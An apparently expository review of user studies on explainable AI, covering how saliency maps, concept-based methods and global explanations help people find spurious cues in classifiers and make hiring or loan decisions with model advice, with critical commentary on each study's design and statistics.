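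The researchers first asked crowd workers to choose between this classifier and a version trained without many of the misleading words. The cleaned version was less accurate on held-out posts, at 88.6 per cent, but more accurate on the web pages, at 69.0 per cent, so anyone going by held-out accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier. Workers saw six posts with explanations from each classifier and said which classifier would do better in the real world. With 100 people in each condition, most chose correctly whichever explanation method they saw, and they did better with selected posts than with random ones. No group saw the posts and predictions without explanations, so the experiment measured the value of choosing posts well more directly than the value of explaining them.

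In the repair experiment, ten workers each looked at ten explained posts and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier without each worker's words, producing ten new classifiers. They showed each of these to five more people and then repeated the step, ending with 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose substantially, although the workers never saw those pages and each round took them only 3.6 minutes on average. Selected posts again worked better than random ones. People who saw selected posts removed 200 words on average, and at least half of these people had marked 174 of those words.

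The task suited them well because anyone who knows a little about religion can see that "Host", as part of a message header, has nothing to do with belief in God. A bank officer would find it harder to say whether a model is wrong to use the length of an applicant's employment. Later researchers extended the method from words to larger units. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer-science graduate students marked spurious concepts in image models in six debugging sessions.

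Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known experiment tested whether people could detect a fault in a model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. Twenty-seven graduate students looked at ten predictions, including a husky in snow that the classifier had labelled a wolf, and said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same ten predictions with explanations.

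| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but everyone had already thought about the question before seeing the explanations, and nearly half had already suspected the snow. No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the study can't show how much of the change came from the explanations rather than from a second look.

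Even so, the experiments gave later researchers a template. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) lists four ways to test whether explanations help developers find bugs. It attributes two of them to Ribeiro and colleagues: asking people to identify a model's wrong reasons, and asking them to pick the bug-free model from a pair.

### Faults that nobody is looking for

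The husky classifier's fault was easier to catch because the students saw it make revealing mistakes. A hospital's model may make no such mistakes until it is used at another hospital. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

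One of the models relied on the background of the photographs. In a separate check on a similar model, the maps clearly marked the background, and most testers noticed that the highlighting was not where they had expected it. Their median ratings for the three kinds of map were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and some testers still recommended the faulty model. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, and gave its predictions as the main reason. People don't need a saliency map to find a fault they can see in the predictions. Explanations matter most when the predictions look right, as with the background model, which the testers were more hesitant to reject.

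Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when nobody knows which fault to look for. They planted faults so that they would know the right answer. To plant one in a model that estimates age from hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. After training, they added the tag to X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups. They counted a model as faulty if it then moved more than 85 per cent of these images to the pre-puberty group, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10 per cent.

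An ideal saliency map of the faulty model would mark only the tag. The real maps came fairly close, with similarity scores between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps of a sound model, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal. For a dog-breed classifier, plain gradient maps matched the ideal better for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). So an engineer who sees the tag highlighted can't conclude that the model uses it.

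An engineer who has never thought about tags may look only at X-rays without them. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and sound models on such images and concluded that the maps would not alert her to the fault. But for three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' maps on the hand X-rays was between 0.35 and 0.39, which they describe elsewhere as weak, so the maps did look different. To notice that difference, though, the engineer would need a sound model's map for comparison, and she normally has only one model.

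They also tested a global method called TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's output for a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. When they supplied the tag as a concept, TCAV detected the faulty model's dependence on it and did not falsely report one in the sound model. When they supplied only medical concepts, TCAV's scores could not distinguish the two models. A global explanation of this kind covers the whole model but only tests the concepts the user supplies. Even with the relevant concept supplied, TCAV struggled to detect a model's reliance on a blurred background, and so did the saliency maps.

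Finally, the researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They told only some of the participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely".

| Display | Unaware: sound model | Unaware: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
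|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who were unaware of the cue gave the faulty model a 4 if they saw only predictions and a 3 if they saw any kind of explanation, a difference that the paper marks as statistically significant. The explanations made people less sure of the model but did not lead them to reject it, since a 3 is the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for these people, which is fair if working means getting them to reject the model but too harsh if it means having any effect.

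Only people who used TCAV and knew about possible cues went as low as 2. So a global display helped most, when people knew what to look for. No group had both TCAV and saliency maps, so the study doesn't show whether local maps could have led people to suspect a cue that they could then test with TCAV.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded to the paper with a way to score how well any type of explanation method can detect spurious correlations when the cue is unknown. According to its subtitle, some methods "may be effective". Such a score can show that an explanation contains a trace of the fault, but a user study is needed to find out whether an engineer would notice the trace and act on it.

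### How professionals use the two kinds

People who build models do seem to move between single cases and general patterns. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, built an interface to learn how professional data scientists interpret models. They chose a type of model that makes pairing easy, the generalised additive model. Its output is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

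The curves are the global explanation, and the height of each curve at a case's value is the local explanation for that case. If the bank used such a model and its curve for missed payments fell by 15 points between zero and two, every applicant with two missed payments would lose 15 points relative to someone with none. An officer would therefore be right to generalise from one refusal to the next. The two explanations also can't contradict each other or the model, because the model consists only of these curves. However, the model can't include interactions between features, such as a long credit history that softens the effect of a missed payment.

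Before building Gamut, Hohman and colleagues asked nine machine-learning researchers and practitioners what they would want to know about a model. They used the answers to choose six functions. Four start from particular cases: explaining a prediction, comparing several predictions, asking what would change one, and finding similar cases. The other two concern the whole model: identifying where it is likely to be wrong and which features matter most. The interface linked a view of the curves, a view of individual explanations and a table of the data.

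Twelve data scientists used Gamut. They had different reasons for interpreting models, and they adapted explanations to their audience, often giving up completeness for simplicity. According to Radensky and colleagues' summary, the data scientists found both global and local explanations useful, but novices preferred local ones and experts preferred global ones. This roughly matches Dhar and colleagues' distinction between operators and developers. Hohman and colleagues intended Gamut to provoke discussion and did not compare it with a simpler display, so their study describes preferences and habits but does not show that Gamut helped people repair models better.

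A readable model can even make mistakes harder to spot. Rong and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with models that predicted house prices. People who had explanations were less able to identify incorrect predictions.

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, applied a similar approach to image classifiers. In preliminary interviews, 18 practitioners said they work out what a model has learned by looking at one image, forming a hypothesis and checking it against more images. For example, someone might see that a classifier recognised a Gila woodpecker by the cactus it was sitting on, and then ask in what share of woodpecker images the cactus mattered. The local explanation suggests the fault and the global one measures how widespread it is, as with postcode on the bank's screen. The practitioners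 start with the single case, the reverse of the order Huber and colleagues proposed for judging agents.

Balayn and colleagues built an interface that supported this way of working and tried it in 18 sessions with practitioners. Two-thirds of the participants identified bugs. They used several kinds of explanation, in no standard order. The explanations sometimes overwhelmed them, and some participants settled on the wrong bug because they read the evidence as confirming what they already suspected. Forming a hypothesis from one image carries this risk, and a global view helps only if the person looks for images that would refute the hypothesis. The study did not measure how many bugs participants would have found with local explanations alone, because everyone had the full interface.

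### Debugging language models

The workers in Ribeiro and colleagues' study could repair a classifier by deleting words, because each word was a separate input with a meaning they could read. A large language model has no comparable list of parts. Researchers try to create one with sparse autoencoders, the networks that Xie and Al-Moubayed used to break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, but someone still has to work out what each feature represents. A developer who wants to switch off the feature behind a fault relies on these descriptions to find it. If a description is wrong, she may disable something useful and leave the fault in place.

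There are too many features for people to describe by hand, so many tools use one language model to write the descriptions and another to grade them. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that hardly anyone checks the result, and that there is no correct answer to check it against. If a description fits badly, the feature itself may be incoherent, which calls for a better autoencoder, or the language model may have misdescribed a coherent feature, in which case only the description needs rewriting.

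DECODE is a visual tool that helps a person tell these cases apart in three stages, starting with structural defects in the features and ending with descriptions that do not match them. On the bank's screen, this would mean checking the labels before anyone relies on the ranking. Kim and colleagues demonstrated DECODE in a case study on 16,384 features and report that it can identify and attribute failures efficiently at that scale. The case study does not measure whether developers then repair a language model faster or more reliably.

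## Image models: showing what was recognised and where

Image models also have internal features that need describing, but a designer can describe them with pictures instead of words. The pictures help show what the model recognised, whereas a saliency map shows only where. Suppose the map for the bank's photograph of a house marks a patch of roof. The model may have recognised missing tiles there, or moss, or only the dark colour of wet slate, and the map would look much the same in each case. A surveyor would accept missing tiles as a reason for a poor rating, but not wet slate.

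*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) argues that people need to know what a model recognises in an image as well as where. It also warns of confirmation bias. For example, a surveyor who expects missing tiles may see the roof highlighted on the image and take that as proof that the model found them.

A designer can show what the model recognised by displaying other images in which the same internal feature mattered. Images of mossy roofs, garden walls and tree trunks would suggest that the feature responds to moss. These images are a narrow global explanation, since they cover only one part of the model. A map of where the feature appears in the current photograph adds the local explanation.

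### Tracing one internal unit at a time

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, presented a method (CRP) that supplies both parts. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, the backward method that Huber and colleagues used for their Pacman agents. The basic rule of that method is

R(i ← j) = [z(i, j) / z(j)] × R(j).

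Here R(j) is the relevance of unit j, z(i, j) is the amount that unit i in the layer below contributed to j's input, and z(j) is the sum of these contributions. The shares add up to R(j), so no relevance is lost between layers. But at the pixels, the relevance of all units is combined into one map.

CRP maps one unit at a time. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every other unit to zero, then propagates the remaining relevance down to the pixels. In an image model, such a unit is usually a channel, a filter applied across the whole image to detect one pattern.

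Suppose the score for "poor repair" is 10, and two channels account for it. One responds to jagged edges and receives 6 points of relevance, 5 from the roof and 1 from some clouds. The other responds to grey surfaces and receives 4 points, 1 from the roof and 3 from the sky.

| | Roof | Sky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagged-edge channel | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Grey-surface channel | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ordinary map | 6 | 4 | 10 |

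The ordinary map contains only the bottom row. It marks the roof more strongly than the sky, which seems sensible, but it doesn't show that four of the ten points came from a channel that responds to grey.

One of Achtibat and colleagues' examples is a photograph of a northern flicker, an American woodpecker. The ordinary map mainly highlighted the bird's head, with its black eye and red stripe. When they separated the channels, the most relevant feature for this prediction was the dotted pattern of the plumage.

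The designer still has to find out what each channel responds to, usually by collecting the images that activate it most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which the channel was most relevant to the prediction, because a channel can respond strongly to something that the model does not use or that counts against the answer. In one network, several channels that responded to buttons and keys became active for both laptops and remote controls. The relevance scores showed that channels for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for typical keyboard layouts did the opposite.

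A developer can also use the method to go from a single prediction to how the model behaves across classes. Achtibat and colleagues started with a photograph of a safe whose saliency map marked a watermark across the middle. They found the channels responsible, and example images showed that these channels picked out white lettering. They then switched the channels off one after another and found that the watermark helped the model but did not decide this prediction. When they searched for other classes that relied on one of the channels, they found watermarks on images of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The same channel also helped the model recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so a developer who had seen only the safe might have deleted it and made the model worse at recognising those classes.

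With this method, the reader has to name what the example images show. "Black eyes" and "dots" are Achtibat and colleagues' own labels, and another person might choose different ones. Mishra and Rzeszotarski (2021) used crowdsourcing for concept-based explanations in *Crowdsourcing and Evaluating Concept-driven Explanations of Machine Learning Models*.

### Finding a planted border

Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP on people recruited from Amazon's crowd-work platform. They trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to use a planted artefact, a thick black border around the picture. Participants looked at explanations for images with the border and said whether the border had affected the prediction. One group of 25 saw CRP maps with example images, and four other groups of 25 each saw ordinary maps made by a different method. The table gives the results for CRP and for the best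 and worst of the ordinary methods.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% | 81% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 52% |

Grad-CAM builds its map from the activations of a late layer of the network, weighted by gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. People given integrated gradients maps did little better than chance, and people given Grad-CAM maps were close to chance when the border had no effect.

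CRP's lead looks solid, with p-values below 0.001 against every other method, although the calculation may be too optimistic. The paper's margins of error match those for 175 independent answers, seven from each of 25 people, but answers from the same person are not independent. Even if people's scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 17-point gap between CRP and Grad-CAM would still be about three standard errors. Achtibat and colleagues write that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences would become significant. That is normal if they set the number beforehand, but a problem if they added people until the differences were significant.

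The experiment shows that the pair worked better than a local explanation alone. No group saw only the example images, which might have been enough, since a row of pictures with black borders would reveal the answer. There was also no group without an explanation. All participants knew which artefact to look for, which was a large advantage in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments on hidden cues.

Participants' confidence and clarity ratings were misleading. Those with integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77 per cent, but performed worst. Those with CRP, the method that worked, were about as confident (76 per cent) but rated their explanations the least clear. A designer who chose a display by clarity ratings would therefore have rejected CRP.

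### Building concepts from many channels

A concept need not correspond to a single channel. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for combinations of channels instead. They take all the images that the model assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, and cut them into crops. For each crop, they record the activation of every channel in one layer. This gives a table A with one row per crop, which they factorise approximately as

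A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W.

Each column of W is a concept, meaning a pattern of activity across the channels, and each row of U lists how much of every concept a crop contains. Suppose a layer has three channels, the concept "tiles" is the pattern (2, 0, 1) and "moss" is (0, 3, 1). A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) then contains two parts tiles and one part moss. The values in U and W can't be negative, so concepts add up and can't cancel each other out. When a concept looks muddled, the method takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer.

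To test whether these sub-concepts make sense to people, Fel and colleagues showed participants five crops and asked them to pick the one from a different concept. Thirty-six machine-learning experts were right 70.2 per cent of the time for the original concepts and 74.8 per cent for the sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. Thirty-seven lay people scored 61.1 and 67.0 per cent (p = 0.043). Guessing would give 20 per cent, so people could usually recognise the concepts, but they still made many errors.

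A concept that people can understand may have no influence on the model's output. In *Best of both worlds*, a network predicts whether a bar is horizontal or vertical, a task to which the bar's colour is irrelevant. TCAV, the concept-testing method that Adebayo and colleagues also studied, still found colour significant in two of the three layers, because the network encodes it.

CRAFT measures influence by multiplying the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and recording how the model's output Y varies. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

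S(i) = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where M₋ᵢ stands for the random multipliers of all the other concepts. The index is the share of the variation that remains, on average, when only concept i is free to change. If removing tiles lowers the score by 3 points, removing moss lowers it by 1, and the two do not interact, their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The effects differ by a factor of three but the indices by a factor of nine, because variance grows with the square of the effect. A reader of a bar chart could easily take the second ratio for the first.

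For the local part, CRAFT works out how much of each concept a new image contains and uses an ordinary saliency method to trace that amount back to the pixels. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a network classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were "dirt", located on the ground, and "ski pants", located on the legs of the spacesuit. Ski pants are common in pictures of people shovelling snow, so naming the concepts makes the mistake understandable, which a heat map over the same areas would not have done.

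### Learning to predict a classifier

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with a procedure from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). Participants study five images with the classifier's answers and the explanations, then predict its answers for seven new images without explanations. They do this three times. The usefulness of an explanation is their accuracy divided by that of people who studied the same images without one.

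The procedure covers three tasks. In the first, the classifier has learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, and half of its answers are wrong, so knowing the animals doesn't help. In the second, it sorts similarly shaped leaves into two plant families. In the third, it tells kit foxes from red foxes, which a standard network often confuses, and half of the answers are again wrong.

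Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 people and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 in each of eight groups per task. Six groups saw different kinds of saliency map and one saw no explanation. The eighth, a control group, saw maps of what stands out to the eye, computed without the classifier. The control maps did not help on any task, so the benefits of the saliency maps can't come merely from having something extra to look at.

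Three of the six methods significantly improved predictions for huskies and wolves, and three did so for leaves, but only SmoothGrad improved both. None helped with the foxes. Fel (2024) concludes more generally in *Sparks of Explainability* that heat maps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but fail in complex ones. The experiment compared local explanations with no explanation and did not test local and global explanations together.

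Fel and colleagues then added one group that saw CRAFT's concepts with their locations and another that saw only the concepts. The table averages each group's accuracy over the three rounds. The first two rows match the figures from Colin and colleagues' experiment, so those groups apparently took part earlier.

| Display | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
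| Best saliency map for the task | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and locations | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

The husky result is some of the better evidence that a paired explanation can work better than either of its parts alone. People who saw concepts and locations scored 9.6 percentage points higher than people who saw only concepts, and 12 points higher than people who saw the best saliency map. The locations may have helped because a crop of something white could show snow or fur, and people can only tell which by seeing where it is in the photograph.

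Fel and colleagues report no significance test for the gap between their two displays. With groups of 32 and 22 people and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, the gap would be about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but the result needs to be replicated. The group sizes listed for this task add up to 76, not the stated total of 84. The saliency maps only approximate CRAFT's local part, since they do not separate one concept from another.

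On the leaf task, showing locations as well as concepts added 1.5 points over concepts alone, and the combination beat the best saliency map by about one point. Both differences could easily be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, there was a significant improvement in two of the three tasks. That may be true compared with no explanation, but only the husky task gives good reason to prefer the combination to either part alone.

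### Why the foxes were harder

Colin and colleagues looked into why saliency maps failed on the foxes. The maps were no less faithful there, measured by how fast the classifier's score fell when the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels. On the other two tasks, the more faithful methods were, if anything, slightly less useful. The fox maps were also no more complicated, judged by how well the image files compressed.

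Colin and colleagues did find a strong correlation with how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A map that highlights the ears of both kinds of fox does not show whether the classifier used the ears' shape, size or colour. They concluded that people may need to know what the model recognised as well as where.

This explanation is plausible, but CRAFT supplied that information, and people scored about seven points lower than those given no explanation, whether or not they also saw the locations. The groups had only 22 and 26 people, so the drop may be chance, but nothing suggests a benefit. Perhaps CRAFT's crops did not show the difference between the foxes, or perhaps nobody can learn such a fine distinction from fifteen pictures. The network's mistakes may also follow no rule simple enough to learn. The correlation is also based on six methods and only three tasks,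 and the tasks differ in much more than how similar the highlighted regions look.

### How precise the location has to be

Saliency methods differ in how detailed their maps are. Integrated gradients scores every pixel, whereas Grad-CAM works on the coarse grid of a late layer and produces blurry patches. If detail were valuable in itself, people should do better with integrated gradients.

People did worse with integrated gradients than with Grad-CAM in the border experiment, at 52 per cent compared with 64. For huskies and wolves, the average over the three rounds was 71.1 per cent with integrated gradients and 82.5 with Grad-CAM. In both tasks, people only had to notice a large area, either the edge of the picture or the snow, and Grad-CAM's soft patches show that well enough. The scattered dots that integrated gradients places along an animal's outline may even have suggested that the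 classifier was looking at the animal.

Leaves are a fairer test of precision, because the useful clues are small, such as the veins or the teeth along the margin. Integrated gradients was significantly better than no explanation in the leaf task, while Grad-CAM was not. But the two methods averaged 83.4 and 82.6 per cent, a negligible difference. The officer with the forty-page bank statement needs to find a single line, and none of these experiments tested a search that narrow.

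### Picking mushrooms with an app

Predicting a classifier's answer is different from deciding whether to follow it. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three studies by computer scientists and psychologists at Johannes Kepler University Linz. Participants used an app to pick mushrooms for a stew. The app was fictitious but ran a real image classifier, which was sometimes wrong. For each photograph, it listed likely species with percentages and showed whether they were edible. Participants then judged whether the mushroom was edible, decided whether to pick it, and rated their trust in the app.

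The first study had 410 participants and a two-by-two design. Half of them received a short lesson on how the app's AI worked in general. Independently of this, half saw an explanation of each prediction, made up of a Grad-CAM map and the most similar images in the model's data (nearest neighbours). People who saw these explanations made significantly more correct decisions, while the lesson had no significant effect.

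The study had all four groups needed to test pairing, but its two results are averages across groups. They therefore do not show whether people who got both the lesson and the individual explanations did better than people who got only the individual explanations. The lesson is also only a rough substitute for a global explanation, because it taught people how the AI works in general, which is less specific than, say, a list of the features the model relies on to recognise a death cap.

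For the second study, the team left out the lesson and built an artificial forest at the 2021 Ars Electronica festival, where visitors searched for model mushrooms and scanned them with a tablet. Data from 328 visitors again showed more correct decisions with individual explanations. Some of the earlier results on self-reported trust did not recur, so the explanations affected people's decisions more reliably than their stated trust in the app.

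Most visitors who had the explanations said they mainly looked at the similar images, and many seemed to struggle with the maps. The first two studies could not show which of the two had helped, so in the third, the team gave 501 people layouts that used one technique at a time, including a new one that linked the highlighted regions to concepts such as parts of a mushroom. The similar images, or nearest neighbours, helped most overall. This fits the case for showing what the model recognised, since people can compare their mushroom with a photograph of a similar one. But the lab does not report a comparison between the similar images alone and the images and maps together, so the maps may still have added some benefit.

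In the third study, the team also sorted the explanations by how convincing they looked, into reassuring ones and worrying ones, such as a map that marked only the forest floor. Nearest neighbours and the new concept-based explanations seemed most effective when a correct answer came with a reassuring explanation or a wrong answer with a worrying one. When a wrong answer comes with a reassuring explanation, a careful user has little information for spotting the mistake, which could be fatal with mushrooms.

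### A map in the right place

A doctor who sees a saliency map centred on a tumour will probably conclude that the model used the tumour. Developers can train models to produce such maps, and often treat better agreement with the tumour's outline as progress. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) tested whether maps that match the outline better also describe the model's computation more faithfully.

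The researchers trained networks to recognise three types of brain tumour in 3,064 scans from 233 patients. One version used ordinary training. The other also rewarded the network for consistent Grad-CAM maps, so flipping a scan, for instance, should also flip its map. They then compared the maps with outlines drawn by radiologists, and separately measured how the networks responded as they removed or restored pixels in order of importance.

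| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important pixel inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | Consistency |
| Share of the map's total inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Consistency |
| Restoring important pixels (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | Consistency |
| Deleting important pixels (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | Ordinary |
| Removing important regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Neither |

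The maps moved towards the tumours, but the three tests of faithfulness disagreed, and their results varied too much across the five splits of the data (standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.07) to show clearly whether faithfulness improved or declined. The study used one dataset, one type of network and one random seed, and had no human participants. It shows that maps can move closer to tumours without becoming clearly more faithful to the model, but not how often this happens.

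In its results for pituitary tumours, both networks recognised the tumour more than 94 per cent of the time, but the most important pixel fell inside it in fewer than 13 per cent of scans. Earlier research found that a model can tell the tumour types in this dataset apart without seeing the tumour, partly from which slice of the brain the scan shows. If a network uses such a shortcut, a map that points away from the tumour may be faithful, and training it to point at the tumour would hide the shortcut from the doctor.

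The same caution applies to maps of single concepts. Fel and colleagues checked CRAFT's ranking by removing concepts in order of importance, and the classifier's score fell faster than with TCAV's ranking. This supports CRAFT's ranking, but it does not test whether the map for "ski pants" marks the pixels that activated that concept. To test that, a developer would have to alter the marked pixels and check that the amount of "ski pants" falls while the other concepts stay roughly the same.

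## Making decisions with AI advice

A loan officer has to decide whether an applicant gets the money, not predict her model's output or repair the model. A second panel is worth including only if it helps her decide more cases correctly. Recruiters similarly read an applicant's file and a model's recommendation, then say yes or no.

### Screening job applicants

*The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation for people screening job applicants with a model's help.

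| Group | What people could ask to see |
|---|---|
| Local | Why the model gave this advice |
| Local and global | Why it gave this advice, and how it behaves in general |
| Data-centric | Statistics describing the training data |
| Hybrid | Statistics on the training data, and an explanation of the model |

The explanations appeared only on request, in the hope that people who have to ask for an explanation will think about it instead of glancing at it and following the advice. Earlier results suggested that this works best for people with a high need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Researchers measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems", one of six used in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

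Cau and Spano (2025) describe more of the design in a later reanalysis, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*. They recruited people online and assigned each to one kind of explanation. After a practice session, participants judged ten applicants from profiles with ten features, including age, education and years of programming experience. The model was right on about 78.5 per cent of its test cases.

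In Cau and Spano's hiring study, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy or over-reliance, although health research had suggested that a hybrid of data statistics and model explanations could help with both. No kind worked significantly better for people with a high or low need for cognition, or for people who scored high or low on two measures of curiosity.

People who asked for help were less confident in their decisions. Cau and Spano suggest that seeking support may undermine self-confidence. But participants chose whether to ask, and people who are unsure have more reason to, so it is at least as likely that low confidence led them to seek help.

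### How large a benefit the study could have missed

The reanalysis kept two of the four groups, 96 people in total, or about 48 per group. Suppose individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* assumed when planning its study. Even if two groups of this size had the same average accuracy, the 95 per cent interval for the true difference would run from about −7 to +7 points.

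A null result from a study of this size therefore makes a ten-point gain from adding the global explanation unlikely. A five-point gain remains plausible, because the study had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true difference that small. A bank would care about five points, which is one more correct decision in every 20 files.

Over-reliance is harder to measure because it can occur only when the advice is wrong. The two groups made at least 594 decisions with correct advice, or about six per person. That leaves no more than four wrong recommendations each. With four cases, chance alone can spread people's scores by 25 points, so the interval around a difference of zero would extend about ten points either way.

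Showing explanations only on request makes a benefit even harder to detect. If people open an explanation for half the applicants, and it improves their accuracy by eight points in those cases, the average gain is only four points. Detecting half the difference takes four times as many people. Something similar happened in Radensky and colleagues' exploratory study, where users with both explanations opened a local one fewer than three times on average. The average gain is still useful to a bank that plans to put the global ranking behind a button, because its officers won't always open it either, but it is much less informative about officers who do read the ranking.

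The choice of groups also limits what the experiment could show. Comparing the local group with the local-and-global group tests whether a global explanation adds anything to a local one. But nobody saw only a global explanation of the model, so the experiment could not have shown that the two together work better than each one alone. All four groups could ask for some explanation, so it also could not have shown that any of the displays works better than advice with no explanation.

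### The same data, analysed again

For the reanalysis, Cau and Spano added data from 146 people in their loan experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025). Each participant decided eight loan applications with advice from a model that was right on 83 per cent of its test cases. The researchers chose the eight so that the advice was wrong on four, and so that the model was confident in half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. Participants earned a bonus of 12 pence for each correct decision.

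Cau and Spano compared "local" explanations with "model-centric" ones in two experiments with 242 people in all, leaving out the hybrid groups. Neither experiment compared local explanations with global ones, although the labels could be read that way.

| Experiment | "Local" group | "Model-centric" group | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | SHAP values | Anchor rules | Two formats of local explanation |
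| Hiring | Feature contributions similar to SHAP values | Apparently the local and global explanations together | A local explanation against the pair |

An Anchor rule gives conditions under which the model's advice for one applicant would almost never change, whatever the applicant's other features, such as "refuse if the applicant has no credit history and earns less than £20,000". The method derives this rule from a single case, although it looks like a general policy, and the rule doesn't cover applicants who don't meet its conditions. In the hiring experiment, Cau and Spano describe the model-centric group as global, but their original paper lists no group that received only a global explanation of the model. The best match is the group that received both global and local explanations. If that is the group they used, half of the reanalysis tests the effect of adding a global explanation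 to a local one, which the label "global" doesn't make clear.

#### When the advice was right

On right advice, people with the local explanation had higher odds of deciding correctly, by a factor of 1.46 (p = 0.030). The standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of about 1.05 to 2.04, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to large. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the coefficients in the paper convert into these percentages of correct decisions:

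| | Low model confidence | High model confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric explanation | 49% | 73% |
| Local explanation | 59% | 81% |

The local explanation added eight or nine percentage points, not the "about 6%" given in the text. The model's confidence, shown as a single number on the screen, had a larger effect on people's decisions, at 22 to 24 points.

That number did not mean the same thing in the two experiments. For hiring, low confidence was a calibrated probability below 0.55, which is close to a coin toss. For loans, it was a score below 44.3 out of 100, derived from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a yes/no prediction with probability p is

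H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

If the researchers used the simplest scaling, 100 × (1 − H), a score of 44.3 corresponds to a probability of 87 per cent. Someone who read "44" as the chance that the advice was right would have trusted the model far less than its estimate warranted.

The comparison also includes only cases in which the advice was right, so a display that merely makes people follow advice more often will look helpful. The loan experiment gives reason to suspect this, because its feature-based explanations did not improve accuracy over all eight applications. Four of the recommendations were right and four were wrong, so a display that made people follow both kinds eight percentage points more often would not change their overall accuracy.

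#### When the advice was wrong

Cau and Spano also looked at wrong advice that the model had given with low confidence, which a careful user should have the best chance of rejecting. For this advice, the effect of local explanations depended on need for cognition (p = 0.041), with over-reliance falling among people with a low need for cognition and rising among people with a high one. Cau and Spano suggest that concrete reasons keep less analytical people from copying the advice, while analytical people use the same reasons to convince themselves that it is right.

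The size of the effect is unclear, because the percentages in the text do not match those implied by the regression table.

| Wrong advice followed | Text: model-centric | Text: local | Table: model-centric | Table: local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | 28% | 11% | 81% | 62% |
| High need for cognition | 17% | 24% | 67% | 80% |

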